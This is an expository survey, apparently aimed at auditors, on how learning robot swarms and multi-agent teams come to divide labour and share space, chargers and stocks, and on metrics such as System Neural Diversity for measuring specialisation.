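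Each robot learned its gripping time by trial and error. It changed the time, kept the new value for a while and compared its rate of reward with the rate before. If the rate had risen, the robot changed the time further in the same direction. Otherwise it undid the change and tried the other direction. In one run, four robots that all began with a gripping time of 210 seconds split into two groups, one with long times and one with short, although nothing in the reward favoured this.

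The results were about the same whether a robot earned reward for its own successful collaborations or for the whole team's. The two rewards align in this task, since every successful collaboration pulls out a stick. They can differ when sticks are longer and need several grips in a row, because a robot then earns its individual reward by handing the stick on, even if a later robot drops it and the team gets nothing.

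The evidence on this harder version is inconsistent. In *Diversity and Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems* (2003), the same researchers found a small advantage for individual reward in almost all settings, but in *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems* (2004), they found that team reward worked better. The reversal may be due to how long robots averaged their reward before judging a change, but the papers don't settle this. An auditor should therefore be wary of applying a result about individual and team reward from one task to another, even a similar one.

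### Diversity and specialisation

Li and colleagues draw a distinction that applies to every team with separate controllers. Diversity is how much the robots differ, whether or not the differences do any good. Specialisation is the part of that diversity that goes with better performance:

S = corr(D, R) × D

Here D is the team's diversity, calculated from the spread of its gripping times, and R is the number of sticks it pulls out per minute. The correlation between D and R is calculated over the course of training. Suppose two teams both finish with a diversity of 4. If the first pulled out more sticks as its gripping times spread, with a correlation of 0.6, its specialisation is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the second pulled out slightly fewer as its gripping times spread, with a correlation of −0.1, its specialisation is −0.4.

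In the 2004 experiments, diversity was roughly the same for all team sizes from two robots to six. Specialisation fell once there were more robots than sticks, and turned negative at six robots. Those six robots still had different gripping times, but a team of six that had to share one gripping time did slightly better. An auditor who looked only for differences would have found them in every team, but would have missed that they slightly reduced the performance of the team of six.

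Li and colleagues acknowledge that S depends on how the team learned, so two identical finished swarms can have different values. Calculating it requires the training logs. S can also be positive when the differences between robots contribute nothing to performance. The robots start out alike and often perform poorly, and as they learn, their performance rises while their settings drift apart, so D and R can increase together. Comparing the team with one whose robots must share a setting gives better evidence of whether the differences help. When Li and colleagues made this comparison, teams with individual gripping times generally did better if there were no more robots than sticks.

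Giving robots more freedom to differ did not always help. In a larger arena with 16 sticks, each needing four grips in a row, the best teams overall were split into four groups, each sharing one gripping time. Learning four gripping times was easier than learning up to 24. In another version, four robots had to grip a heavy stick at the same time. Small teams all settled on a gripping time of about 300 seconds, although the researchers had expected more specialisation. With so few robots for so many sticks, each robot had to fill every role, and no single gripping time could suit all the roles.

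All these results come from a probabilistic model of the robots. Its earlier predictions for real robots with fixed gripping times were accurate, but Li and colleagues did not test the learned teams on hardware.

### Passing and goalkeeping in simulated soccer

Neural networks can learn much richer roles than a waiting time. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) trained simulated soccer teams of two and five physically identical players. Their opponents followed a hand-written strategy and became faster and more accurate as training went on. In one version of the game, players moved the ball by running into it, and in the other they could also kick it.

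All players on a team received the same reward: 100 points for a goal, minus 100 for conceding one, and a smaller amount for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Before the opponents appeared, the team also earned a little when its nearest player approached the ball. It earned nothing specifically for passing, defending or keeping goal.

The researchers compared three kinds of team. In homogeneous teams, the players shared one controller and would all act alike in the same situation. In unconstrained teams, the players could differ as much as training led them to. In the third kind, the training method held System Neural Diversity (SND) at a chosen level. SND is the average distance between the actions teammates would choose given the same observations.

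With two players a side, homogeneous teams mostly learned to chase the ball together. When an opponent won it, both players were too far forward to defend. Unconstrained teams did better, but teams held to a suitable level of diversity did best. Without kicking, an SND of 0.2 worked well, while 0.1 was too low and 0.5 too high. With kicking, the best level was 0.75. These teams learned to pass. In one example, a player ran straight towards the opponents' goal while its teammate dribbled into the corner and sent the ball across.

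With five players a side and no kicking, teams with controlled diversity scored in almost every match by the end of training. Homogeneous teams averaged 0.75 on a scale from −1 (conceding in every match) to 1 (scoring in every match). In the kicking game, unconstrained teams failed altogether. Bettini and colleagues attribute this to the players becoming so different that they could not share skills they all needed, such as dribbling.

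Some of the five-a-side teams with controlled diversity developed a goalkeeper. One player stayed in its own goal area and intercepted attacks, and its controller differed much more from its teammates' controllers than theirs did from each other. The researchers calculated what the goalkeeper's controller would do in each teammate's position and found that it would tend to head back towards its own goal from all of them. This is good evidence that the role lay in the controller and not just in the player's position.

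It is less clear how reliably a goalkeeper appears. Bettini and colleagues show selected matches and the distances between controllers, but do not report how many training runs produced a goalkeeper. Each setting had three runs, too few to establish a rate even if all three had produced one.

In a final test, the best diverse team played 10,000 matches against the best homogeneous team and won 50.6% of them. The other 49.4% included draws as well as defeats, because a match without a goal ends in a draw, so the contest was less even than the win rate alone might suggest. The two teams had scored about equally well against the scripted opponent, so the difference appeared only against a new one. The 10,000 matches compare these two teams precisely, but comparing the training methods would require many trained teams of each kind.

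### How much of this was unprompted

Bettini and colleagues call the soccer strategies "purely emergent" because nobody told the players what to do, but the training method required the players to differ. The researchers compare this method to a coach who encourages players to do different things. The players also started each five-a-side match in a formation of one, two and two, which may have helped roles to develop.

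Results like these are easier to compare if they are graded by what the designers left open:

- *Open*: the robots may differ, but neither the reward nor the training method pushes them to.
- *Pushed*: the reward or the training method favours differences, without settling who does what.
- *Assigned*: the designers decide the jobs or the groups in advance, as with the separately trained droppers and collectors of Leopardi and colleagues.

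The split between patient and impatient stick-pullers is open, while the goalkeeper is pushed.

In a game of tag, forcing two chasers to behave more differently almost doubled their reward, which they earned by touching a target that tried to escape. The chasers reached an SND of 0.3 when Bettini and colleagues left them free to differ, but both still ran straight at the target, as homogeneous chasers did. When the researchers held the SND at 0.6, the chasers learned to ambush the target from both sides of an obstacle, or to have one block its escape while the other closed in. The unconstrained chasers were diverse but had no useful division of labour, which is the case Li's distinction was meant to identify.

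Another of their experiments produced an open result, although its robots were physically different. A large and a small robot, joined by a rigid bar, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. Both gaps were wide enough for either robot until, after 100 rounds of training, one narrowed so that only the small robot fitted. Success then fell to about half. Robots with separate controllers learned over the following rounds to send the large one through the wide gap. Robots with a shared controller never did, because their observations did not include their own size.

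The researchers then widened the gap again, and both teams returned to full success. When the gap narrowed a second time, the team with separate controllers was unaffected, while the other failed as before. While the gap was wide again, an auditor could not have told from success rates that only one team had learned a division of labour, but the SND differed between the two teams.

Players that share a controller can still divide the work and produce a goalkeeper, however, if they observe different things, although Bettini and colleagues argue that homogeneous players cannot develop this role. In a variant with a large, slow goalie, medium defenders and small, fast attackers, homogeneous players worked out their roles from their starting positions. When the researchers lined the players up in random order, the homogeneous players all followed the same strategy, while players with different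 controllers kept their roles. Auditors can shuffle the starting positions in other swarms to help show whether a role depends on the robot or on where it starts.

### Quadruped soccer and its claim of dynamic roles

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, ran learned soccer policies on real four-legged robots. Each robot first learned to walk, dribble and kick. A second policy learned to choose one of these skills and a direction five times a second. It trained with MAPPO, a common algorithm for multi-agent reinforcement learning, and with self-play, in which attackers and defenders took turns training against earlier versions of each other. The main game had two attackers and one defender. On a 10 by 8 metre pitch, the robots found the ball with their own sensors and shared only their positions with each other.

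Su and colleagues report that passing, interception and "dynamic role allocation" emerged. Teammates run the same policy, so any roles must come from what each robot senses, as in the leafcutter arena. They also say that the robots received no explicit reward for coordinating, but two of the reward terms complicate this claim. A robot earned a bonus for approaching the ball only if it was the closest member of its team, and it lost points for getting too close to other robots. Together these terms favour one robot going to the ball while the other keeps its distance, which already outlines two roles. The bonus was tiny compared with the 1,000 points for a goal, but a robot could earn it repeatedly during a match. The result is classed as "pushed" under the grades above.

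The evidence for roles comes from selected matches and from value maps, which show how much future reward the trained network predicts for different positions of the ball or robot. In one real match, the maps gave higher values to positions that favoured a pass, and the attackers passed and scored. In simulation, the same attackers passed against one defender and ran alone against another, which is reasonable evidence that their tactics depend on the opponent.

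It is weak evidence that the robots swap roles. To show that, the researchers would need to record which robot did which job and how often they switched. In the passes they describe in detail, Attacker 1 always passes, and Attacker 2, or the human who replaced it in one match, always receives. Each game began with the ball near one particular attacker, so the starting layout could explain this pattern without the robots allocating roles during play.

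Another test suggests that starting positions mattered. Against a simple defender that always chased the ball, the attackers won 89.2% of 1,000 simulated games from their usual starting area, but 68.9% when they started from a larger area. Varying the defender's starting position instead had a smaller effect, lowering the attackers' win rate to 81.9%. These figures don't show whether the robots kept their roles in the games they lost, which an operator who relied on one robot to pass and another to shoot would want to know.

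### Rewards and groupings that build in differences

The push is stronger in the foraging team of O'Flynn and Šiljak, where four teammates run altered copies of the learner's network. Five opponents compete with them for items on a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Whenever a robot collects an item, its reward is

R = R_c + R_c(w_e R_e + w_a R_a)

R_c is the basic reward for the item. R_a grows with the robot's distance from its teammates, R_e grows with its closeness to opponents, and the weights w_a and w_e set how much each counts. The researchers had two roles in mind. "Explorers" would earn their bonuses mostly from R_a, and "disruptors" would earn theirs mostly from R_e.

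O'Flynn and Šiljak measured how the robots' roles differed, which many papers on emergent roles don't do. One teammate, Ally 1, received 78.64% of its reward from the bonus for distance, over ten percentage points more than any other robot. They conclude that it had become more of an explorer. But they report this breakdown for only one training configuration, and don't compare it with training without the bonuses or with unaltered copies. So it doesn't show that either the bonuses or the changes to the copies caused the difference.

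Treating Ally 1 as one robot with one role is also a problem because the breakdown covers all of training, during which Ally 1 had nine successive controllers. The training had ten stages, and the teammates joined in the second. At the start of each stage, they received fresh copies of the learner's current network with new random changes. A stable role would have to persist through each replacement, and nothing in the method passes a role from an old copy to the new one. A better test would freeze the final controllers and compare where each robot collects over many matches with shuffled starting places.

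In *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, Van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024) divided 20 simulated robots into two groups of ten and gave each group its own small neural network, but did not assign the groups roles. The swarm had to find the brightest spot in a large arena, though no robot could sense the direction of the light by itself. Artificial evolution scored the networks only on the average brightness at the robots' positions, with no credit for the groups behaving differently.

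The two groups evolved distinct behaviours, and the whole swarm performed more robustly than a swarm using either behaviour alone. The gain in robustness matters more for an auditor because it suggests a useful division of labour. Some difference in behaviour was likely from the start, since most of each network consisted of random connections that differed between the groups and that evolution could not change.

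### Pushing, carrying and flying

According to *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), real-world examples of reinforcement learning for robots that cooperate and compete in teams "remain elusive". Existing demonstrations usually show that a team completed its task, but give less evidence about what each robot did.

A box-pushing task in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better candidates for a division of roles. Two four-legged robots learned separate models of how their actions affect the world, and shared a team reward. They planned in turn, and one sent its intended path to the other. In simulation and on real robots, they took up positions on opposite sides of a large box. In the real run, Robot 1 did most of the pushing while Robot 2 steered with small sideways movements.

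The researchers shuffled the planning order during training so that neither robot learned to always plan first, which makes it less likely that the method assigned the roles. The evidence is still limited to the robots' paths and speeds in the runs the researchers show. Swapping the robots' starting sides would show whether Robot 2 had learned to steer or whether the robot on that side always steers. The same robots also gave way to each other at a narrow gate, but this too is only traffic behaviour.

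Robots may not need roles to carry an object together, though their close coordination is easily mistaken for division of labour. Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025), in *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, trained four-legged robots with arms to squeeze an object between them, lift it and move it. The robots share a policy, and the reward encourages each one to behave as if it were rigidly attached to the load. This worked for teams of two to ten in simulation, and on real robots with light objects.

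*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) describes three small drones chasing two others in a 3.6 by 5 metre arena, and a version with four-legged robots. A successful chase would not by itself show that the pursuers had different roles, because in Bettini's game of tag both chasers could earn reward while doing the same thing.

Designers supplied most of the roles in the drone volleyball study *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained teams of three drones, mainly in simulation. Each drone had seven skills, including passing, setting up an attack and attacking, and the researchers wrote a separate reward for each one. A central network chose which skill each drone used. The paper describes role switching as emergent, but the network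 could choose only from the skills the researchers had defined.

One change was unplanned. At first, in every attack, one drone passed the ball, another (the setter) set it up and a third (the attacker) hit it over the net. After the skills and the central strategy had trained together, the setter sometimes hit the ball straight over, leaving the attacker to hover. Because the setter's skill was still called "set", an auditor who read the roles from the skill names in the logs would have missed the change, but could have found it in a record of which drone last touched the ball.

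*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven language-model agents, each with its own adapted weights and no role label, in a game called Cleanup. Three agents collected about 57 to 60 apples each, three collected none and worked as cleaners, and one hardly moved. In a cooking game, the same training method produced one agent that mostly loaded onions and another that waited about 72% of the time. That team still earned a high reward, so neither a high reward nor a clear difference between agents is enough to show that they shared the work.

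The table compares the main cases by grade and by the evidence for roles.

| Study | Robots | Tested in | What earned reward | Grade | Evidence for roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, stick-pulling | 2–6, up to 24 in variants | Simulation | Sticks pulled out, or a robot's own collaborations | Open | Groups of gripping times; comparison with uniform teams |
| Bettini and colleagues, soccer | 2 or 5 a side | Simulation | Goals and ball progress | Pushed by the training method | Selected matches; distances between controllers |
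| Bettini and colleagues, two gaps | 2 of different sizes | Simulation | Passing the wall and reaching the goal | Open | Success after a gap narrows, against a shared controller |
| Su and colleagues, soccer | 2 against 1 | Simulation and real | Goals, ball progress, nearest robot approaching the ball | Pushed by the reward | Selected matches; value maps |
| O'Flynn and Šiljak, foraging | 5 against 5 | Simulation | Items, with bonuses for location | Pushed by the reward and altered copies | Share of reward from one bonus |
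| Van Diggelen and colleagues, light-seeking | 20 in two groups | Simulation | Average brightness | Groups assigned, jobs open | Behaviour of each group; comparison with single-behaviour swarms |
| Zhao and colleagues, box-pushing | 2 | Simulation and real | Shared task reward | Open | Paths and speeds in selected runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, volleyball | 3 a side | Mainly simulation | Individual skills, then winning and hitting the ball | Assigned, except the two-touch attack | Example match |

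## Sharing of space, stores and energy

Robots that work in the same place have to share its doorways, stocks and chargers, and they can learn to do so without explicit rules for sharing. A robot may give way at a crowded entrance, leave goods where others can pick them up (as the droppers do at the leafcutter cache), limit what it takes from a common stock, or leave a charger when another robot approaches. Sharing does not require roles, since all the robots may do the same job and give way equally often. But it usually requires some robot to give up time, energy or work. An operator who looks only at the team's total output may not notice that the same robot always gives these up, or that one robot gains by obstructing the rest.

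### Giving way in a crowd

*Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* (Kaminka and Douchan, 2025) studies robots that collect items and learn how to react when another robot is in the way. Each robot has a few ready-made manoeuvres, such as backing off or heading for the emptiest direction, and chooses one whenever a collision is imminent. It cannot communicate with the others or count the swarm's deliveries, so it learns from two durations it can measure itself, the avoidance time A spent on the manoeuvre and the working time P between the manoeuvre and the next collision.

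Avoidance time can be measured in place of deliveries under simple assumptions. If robots collect items at a steady rate while working, collect nothing while avoiding each other, and have the same running costs either way, the swarm collects the most when its total avoidance time is lowest.

The first reward, which Kaminka and two colleagues introduced in 2010, is the Effectiveness Index:

EI = A / (A + P)

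Despite the name, a lower value is better, so each robot tries to minimise it. The 2010 work conjectured that the whole swarm would benefit if every robot did this. Kaminka and Douchan explain why it may not, using the example of a nest entrance where some robots are bringing items in while others are trying to leave. The incoming robots should back off, but that would lengthen their own avoidance time. If they push forward, they improve their own scores but trap the robots inside.

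The corrected reward, the Aligned Effectiveness Index, adds the delay that a robot causes to others:

AEI ≈ (A + n × D) / (A + P)

Here n is the number of other robots affected and D is the estimated delay to each. The formula comes from comparing the sum of all the robots' indices with what the sum would be if this robot were absent. If robots could calculate that difference exactly, any change that improved a robot's own score would also improve the sum. The derivation assumes that every collision involves the whole swarm and that the same combination of manoeuvres always has the same outcome, which is not true of real robots.

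Suppose that pushing through takes a robot 2 seconds of a 10-second cycle and delays three neighbours by 1 second each. This scores 2/10 = 0.2 under the first reward and (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5 under the corrected one. Backing off takes 4 seconds of the cycle and delays nobody, so it scores 0.4 under both. A robot trained on the first reward will learn to push through, while one trained on the corrected reward will learn to back off. Backing off is better for the swarm because the robots lose 4 seconds to avoidance in total instead of 5.

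Real robots could not make this calculation because they cannot know how long they delay their neighbours. Kaminka and Douchan suggest using the number of robots nearby for n and estimating D from the robot's own experience, for example as its average avoidance time over all past collisions or the average for its quickest manoeuvre. These estimates are the same whichever manoeuvre the robot chooses. In the example above, the quickest manoeuvre takes 2 seconds, so the second estimate sets D to 2. With three neighbours nearby, pushing through now scores (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8 and backing off scores (4 + 6)/10 = 1.0, so the robot pushes through after all. Setting D to the time the robot has just spent doesn't help either, because it multiplies both scores by 1 + n and leaves their order unchanged.

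In practice, these estimates mainly discourage frequent collisions. Suppose that pushing through takes 2 seconds but leads to another collision within a 5-second cycle, while backing off takes 9 seconds of a 20-second cycle. The first reward scores pushing through at 0.4 and backing off at 0.45, which favours pushing through because lower is better. With three neighbours and D at 2 seconds, the corrected scores are 1.6 and 0.75, which favours backing off. When a developer describes a reward as aligned with the swarm's interests, an auditor should ask how the robots estimate the harm they cause to others.

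### Uniform and mixed swarms

Kaminka and Douchan tested these rewards in Alphabet Soup, a warehouse simulator from the engineers of Kiva Systems. Robots carry buckets of letters to stations that assemble words. When two robots were about to collide, each moved in the emptiest direction for either 20 milliseconds or 2 seconds.

The researchers first set the mix by hand in swarms of 20 robots. The swarms did best when the robots used the short version about 30% to 50% of the time, and worst when they all used the same version. This was true whether each robot always used one version or chose at random at every collision. So at least some of the benefit does not depend on lasting roles, just as the two taxis that toss coins do better than two that always make the same choice.

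Robots that learned from the first reward also ended up mixed, and did better than the hand-set mixtures. The corrected reward is less clearly an improvement. With ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice from experience, the uncorrected reward gave the best results. A corrected version did best only with a variant of Q-learning that gives more weight to longer cycles. This is not surprising, since the estimates of D are such a poor guide to the harm a particular manoeuvre does.

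The researchers also used real Krembots, cylindrical robots 6.5 cm across, on a table measuring 150 by 80 cm. The robots wandered between 11 stations and a lit home area, and each visit to a station counted as collecting an item. They could evade each other for either half a second or 10 seconds. Each run lasted an hour, and the results cover the last 15 minutes. With four robots, the best swarm was uniform and always used the half-second evasion. With eight, the best was a mixed swarm that had learned from the first reward and used each evasion length about half the time.

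Each robot in a team of eight has half as much room as in a team of four, which may explain the difference, but comparing only two team sizes can't show at what size the change happens. An operator who adds robots should therefore check again how they give way. The time spent on evasions may also be uneven. If each of the eight robots settled on one version, half of them spent 20 times as long on every evasion as the others. The swarm's total doesn't show whether this happened, so an auditor would need each robot's record.

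In a later study, *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) found that a selfish reward does not always harm the swarm. They simulated 4 to 36 Krembots. Their main reward includes a penalty for the time other robots lose, which each robot again estimates from its own avoidance time. When they replaced this reward with a selfish one, working time minus avoidance time, one type of learner, which used all eight of a robot's sensors together, collected far fewer items. Another type, which had a separate small learner for each sensor, did about as well as before.

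Shtossel and Kaminka have no explanation for this. Until someone finds one, an auditor can treat a selfish reward as a reason to test whether the robots obstruct each other, but not as proof that they will.

### Taking turns at a charger

Robots can also learn to share energy without a rule for taking turns. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) evolved controllers for five identical simulated robots that shared a charger with room for one. The score was 0.9 times the fraction of robots still running at the end plus 0.1 times the robots' average energy level, with no reward for leaving the charger.

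The successful controllers produced three patterns. In the first, a charging robot left the charger when another approached, wandered and came back later. In the second, it also left but circled the charger until its energy ran low. In the third, a robot stayed until it had enough energy, then waited almost motionless nearby until it needed more. Waiting saved energy because a stationary robot used half as much as one at full speed.

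Evolution often failed to find any of them. When the researchers selected controllers by score, 10 of 30 runs came close to the maximum, and another 10 produced no controller that kept even one robot running reliably. In some of the low-scoring runs, the first robot to find the charger stayed there until the end and the other four ran out of energy. This still scored higher than losing all five, since one survivor adds 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18 to the score. Selecting for small improvements in score can therefore produce hoarding and then no further improvement. Novelty search, which selects controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones, reliably found controllers that kept four or five robots running, provided that it measured difference by survival and energy alone.

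The charger supplied 100 units of energy a second, and five robots at full speed together used 50, so a shortage of energy did not cause the failures.

*Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz, 2026) provides the strongest recent example, although it concerns simulated delivery vehicles, not robots in a shared workspace. About half the vehicles could not finish a shift on their starting charge. All the vehicles ran the same policy, with no central controller and no messages between them. At each stop, a vehicle chose whether to charge, where, and how much. A completed route earned 1 point, and a failed one earned −1 plus a small credit for progress. There was no separate reward for avoiding queues.

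The policies were trained on four cities and tested on 20. The best policy completed 98.6% of shifts on time, compared with 73% for vehicles that went to the nearest station whenever their battery was low. A planner given all information in advance completed 99.5%. Training reduced the average wait at a charger from about 45 minutes to under 2, as vehicles learned to avoid busy stations and to charge only partially.

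The turn-taking emerged, but the designers supplied most of what the vehicles needed for it. Every station broadcast how many of its connectors were busy. A formula from queueing theory then estimated how much charge a vehicle would gain there in half an hour, allowing for the queue. The best policy also started as a copy of the nearest-station rule. This starting point probably did not produce the coordination, because the rule ignored queues and policies that evolved without that starting point still completed 96.8% of shifts.

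The score counted only the fleet's own shifts, although other vehicles used the same stations. A fleet could meet its targets partly by making those vehicles wait longer, so an auditor would also need their waiting times.

In other systems, the designers programmed the sharing. Patel, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DREAM*, trained a network to assign destinations to three simulated robots so as to minimise their total energy use. The robots learned to navigate, but the researchers wrote the objective that determined which robot went where. The researchers also wanted the whole team to keep running, which a low total does not guarantee. For example, a plan in which three robots use 1, 1 and 7 units takes less energy than one in which each uses 4, but it might drain the third robot's battery.

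Robots sometimes wait a long time to charge because there are too few chargers. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes simulated robots under a programmed dispatcher. With a single 1 kW charger, the average wait ranged from about 20 minutes for two robots with small batteries to 487 minutes for six with large ones. Two 2 kW chargers cut the wait for four or six robots to between 3 and 21 minutes. The single charger supplied 0.9 kW after losses, too little to keep even one robot working continuously, since an active robot used 1.5 kW. An auditor should compare the power supplied with the power used before blaming long waits on a learned policy.

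### Working for a common stock

When robots draw on the same stock, some may have to maintain it or leave it alone so that others can use it. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* covers both cases in simulated games where every agent learned from the team's total reward.

In Cleanup, where the agents had split into eaters and cleaners, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough, so the eaters depended on the cleaners. Eating apples earns reward and cleaning the river doesn't, but the cleaners lost no reward in training because every agent was rewarded equally for each apple eaten. If each agent had needed to eat apples to keep running, the cleaners would have shut down under the same arrangement. An auditor should check whether the robots share only the reward or also the resource they need.

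In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches. A patch recovers as long as one apple remains, but an empty patch never grows back. Before training, the agents emptied all six patches by about step 200 of 400. After training, an average of about 2.5 patches survived to the end, and roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. The number of apples they ate rose more modestly, from about 77 to 98. An operator who looked only at the harvest might miss the overuse until no apples were left.

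In Overcooked, one of the two agents mostly waited, although both could do the whole job. Each had its own half of the kitchen, with everything needed to make soup, and they never passed each other an ingredient. When the researchers ran each agent alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two.

The paper describes the two agents as a worker and an idler, but its figures suggest that the idler contributed something. Teams trained in the same way averaged 6.8 deliveries, almost three more than the better agent managed alone. The comparison is rough, since working alone may also have put the better agent in situations it had not learned to handle. Still, the high team reward did not come from close cooperation, and one agent's capacity went largely unused.

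In a second kitchen, one half had the ingredients and the other had the pots and serving window, so the agents had to pass ingredients across a counter. Trained teams delivered 7.6 soups on average. The layout prevented either agent from delivering soup alone, so the pair's deliveries are the evidence that they cooperated.

The agents earned good reward but cooperated poorly across several training runs and models. The researchers checked which agent took which role in only one run.

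### Exchange and tolerated theft

Agents can also learn to trade when each has its own reward. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) gives an early example. Four simulated agents, each with its own policy, gathered fruit on one side of a grid and greens on the other. At each step, an agent earned 1 point if it ate both foods and 0.1 if it ate only one. It also earned a point for each new item it gathered, but none for picking up food another agent had dropped. At night, agents lost up to 10 points a step in the dark, so they met around a campfire in the middle of the grid.

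The agents could pick up food and put it down, but had no action for trading. For about 55,000 training iterations they waited by the fire, and then they began to exchange food. Two agents would stand a square apart, each drop half a unit, and swap places to collect what the other had left. This happened in four of the five trials, with agents exchanging about three units of fruit and three of greens each night.

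The researchers then took control of individual agents to see how the others would respond. If an agent took its own food back or grabbed its partner's without leaving any, the partner always withdrew its offer. The pairs were less careful about outsiders, and the researchers stole food from seven of the eight pairs.

In the fifth trial, one agent regularly dropped some greens for a second agent before trading with a third. When the researchers stopped it from dropping the greens, the second agent moved between the traders and got in their way. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further trials with unequal supplies of fruit and greens. The test of withholding the greens is suggestive, but a person controlled the first agent during the attempted trades,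 so its movements also differed from usual.

The trading depended on the strong penalty for being out at night. With a weaker penalty, agents stayed out to gather both foods for themselves. With no penalty, some dropped food they didn't need, but hardly any gave food in return. So although the researchers didn't program the agents to trade, they created conditions in which agents benefited from trading.

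This was a grid game with four agents, so it provides little evidence about how often robots would trade. It does show that a record of transfers can mislead. In the fifth trial, the agent that left greens for another would appear generous in such a record, but it left them so that the other agent would not obstruct it.

### Who bears the cost

An auditor should record how sharing affects each robot, including the time it spends giving way and waiting to charge, its lowest battery level, and the work it completes. Averages are not enough, because an average wait of 10 minutes across five robots could mean that each waited 10 minutes or that one waited 50 and the rest did not wait. The record should also cover several charging cycles, because an arrangement that looks unfair over an hour may even out over a day.

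Unequal burdens are not always a fault. An operator may not mind if one of several identical robots usually gives way, as long as that robot still completes enough work and can recharge. The imbalance is more serious if a robot regularly runs out of power, or if the burden falls on people and vehicles outside the team.

The same behaviour in the logs can be useful or harmful, and often a simple comparison or trial will help to tell which.

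| What the logs show | Useful explanation | Harmful explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot waits most of the time | It leaves room or spares a common stock | It leaves its share of the work to others | Run the team without it, and compare both output and remaining stock |
| A robot spends little time avoiding others | Its route is clear | Others always have to give way to it | Add up the delays of the robots it meets |
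| A robot occupies a charger for a long time | Its battery is low and nobody is waiting | It keeps charging while others run out | Compare its battery level with those of the robots waiting |
| A robot leaves goods for another | The other robot needs them for its work | The other robot obstructs it otherwise | Withhold the goods in simulation and watch the other robot |

Removing a robot from the team also reduces crowding, which can raise output even if that robot was useful. To allow for this, an auditor can remove each of the other robots in turn and compare the results.

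## Measuring division of labour from policies and logs

To compare two swarms, or one swarm before and after retraining, an auditor needs a number for how far the robots divide the work. The auditor can give all the controllers the same observations and compare what each would do, or use the logs to count what each robot did. These two methods can give completely different results, because robots can divide the work with identical controllers or all do the same job despite having different ones.

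### System Neural Diversity

The soccer experiments held their teams at chosen levels of System Neural Diversity (SND). Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, explain how to calculate it. Run the swarm several times and save every observation that any robot makes. Then present each saved observation to every controller. A learned controller usually outputs a probability distribution, for example a bell curve centred on 0.4 metres a second, and the robot draws its action from that. For each pair of robots, the distance between their distributions, averaged over the B saved observations, is

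d(i, j) = (1/B) Σ_o W₂(π_i(o), π_j(o))

where π_i(o) is the distribution that robot i's controller outputs for observation o. SND is the average of these distances over all pairs of the n robots:

SND = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} d(i, j)

A score of zero means that the controllers match on every saved observation. There is no upper limit.

The Wasserstein distance, W₂, measures how far sand must travel, when moved as efficiently as possible, to turn a heap shaped like one distribution into a heap shaped like the other. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it equals √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²). When the standard deviations are equal, this is the distance between the means.

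Many machine-learning papers instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same actions. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same spread σ, it is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). If the means are 1 apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 when σ is 1, 50 when σ is 0.1 and 5,000 when σ is 0.01, while the Wasserstein distance is always 1. Trained controllers often give nearly all the probability to a narrow range of actions, so the KL divergence can become very large even though the robots' mean actions are no further apart. The KL divergence between two robots can also exceed the sum of their divergences from a third, which a true distance doesn't allow.

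If three robots' outputs have means of 0, 0 and 1 and the same spread, the pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, so SND is 2/3.

The observations come from actual runs because a controller may do almost anything in situations unlike those in its training. Bettini and colleagues use several runs because a single one may cover too few situations. But pooling observations is a problem when robots have settled in different places. A goalkeeper's controller may never have received observations from the far end of the pitch, yet the calculation includes what it would do there. An auditor can check how much this matters by recalculating SND from only the situations that both robots in a pair have encountered.

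SND also depends on the units of the actions. Recording speeds in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies the score by 100, so two scores are comparable only if the action scales match.

Averaging can hide a difference that is brief or confined to one robot. In a version of the two-gap task where the gaps always differed in size, SND fell during training even though the robots had learned to choose the right gaps. Bettini and colleagues explain that the robots needed to behave differently only while lining up. If n − 1 robots behave identically and the remaining one is at distance x from each of them, SND is 2x/n. That is 0.4x in a team of five but 0.02x in a swarm of 100, where a lone specialist would be easy to miss.

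The table of pairwise distances still shows the specialist. In the team of five, the odd robot's distances add up to 4x and each teammate's to x, so the odd robot accounts for half of the total. Bettini and colleagues tested such tables on teams of four simulated robots that had between one and four goals among them. Robots with the same goal had small distances between them. The teams all earned the same reward, so comparing rewards would not have revealed these differences.

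### Hierarchic Social Entropy

Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, takes a different approach, which is to sort the robots into groups. If a fraction p_g of the robots belongs to group g, the entropy of the grouping is

H = −Σ_g p_g log₂ p_g

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain we are about which group a randomly chosen robot belongs to. It is zero if all the robots are in one group and 1 bit if they are split evenly between two.

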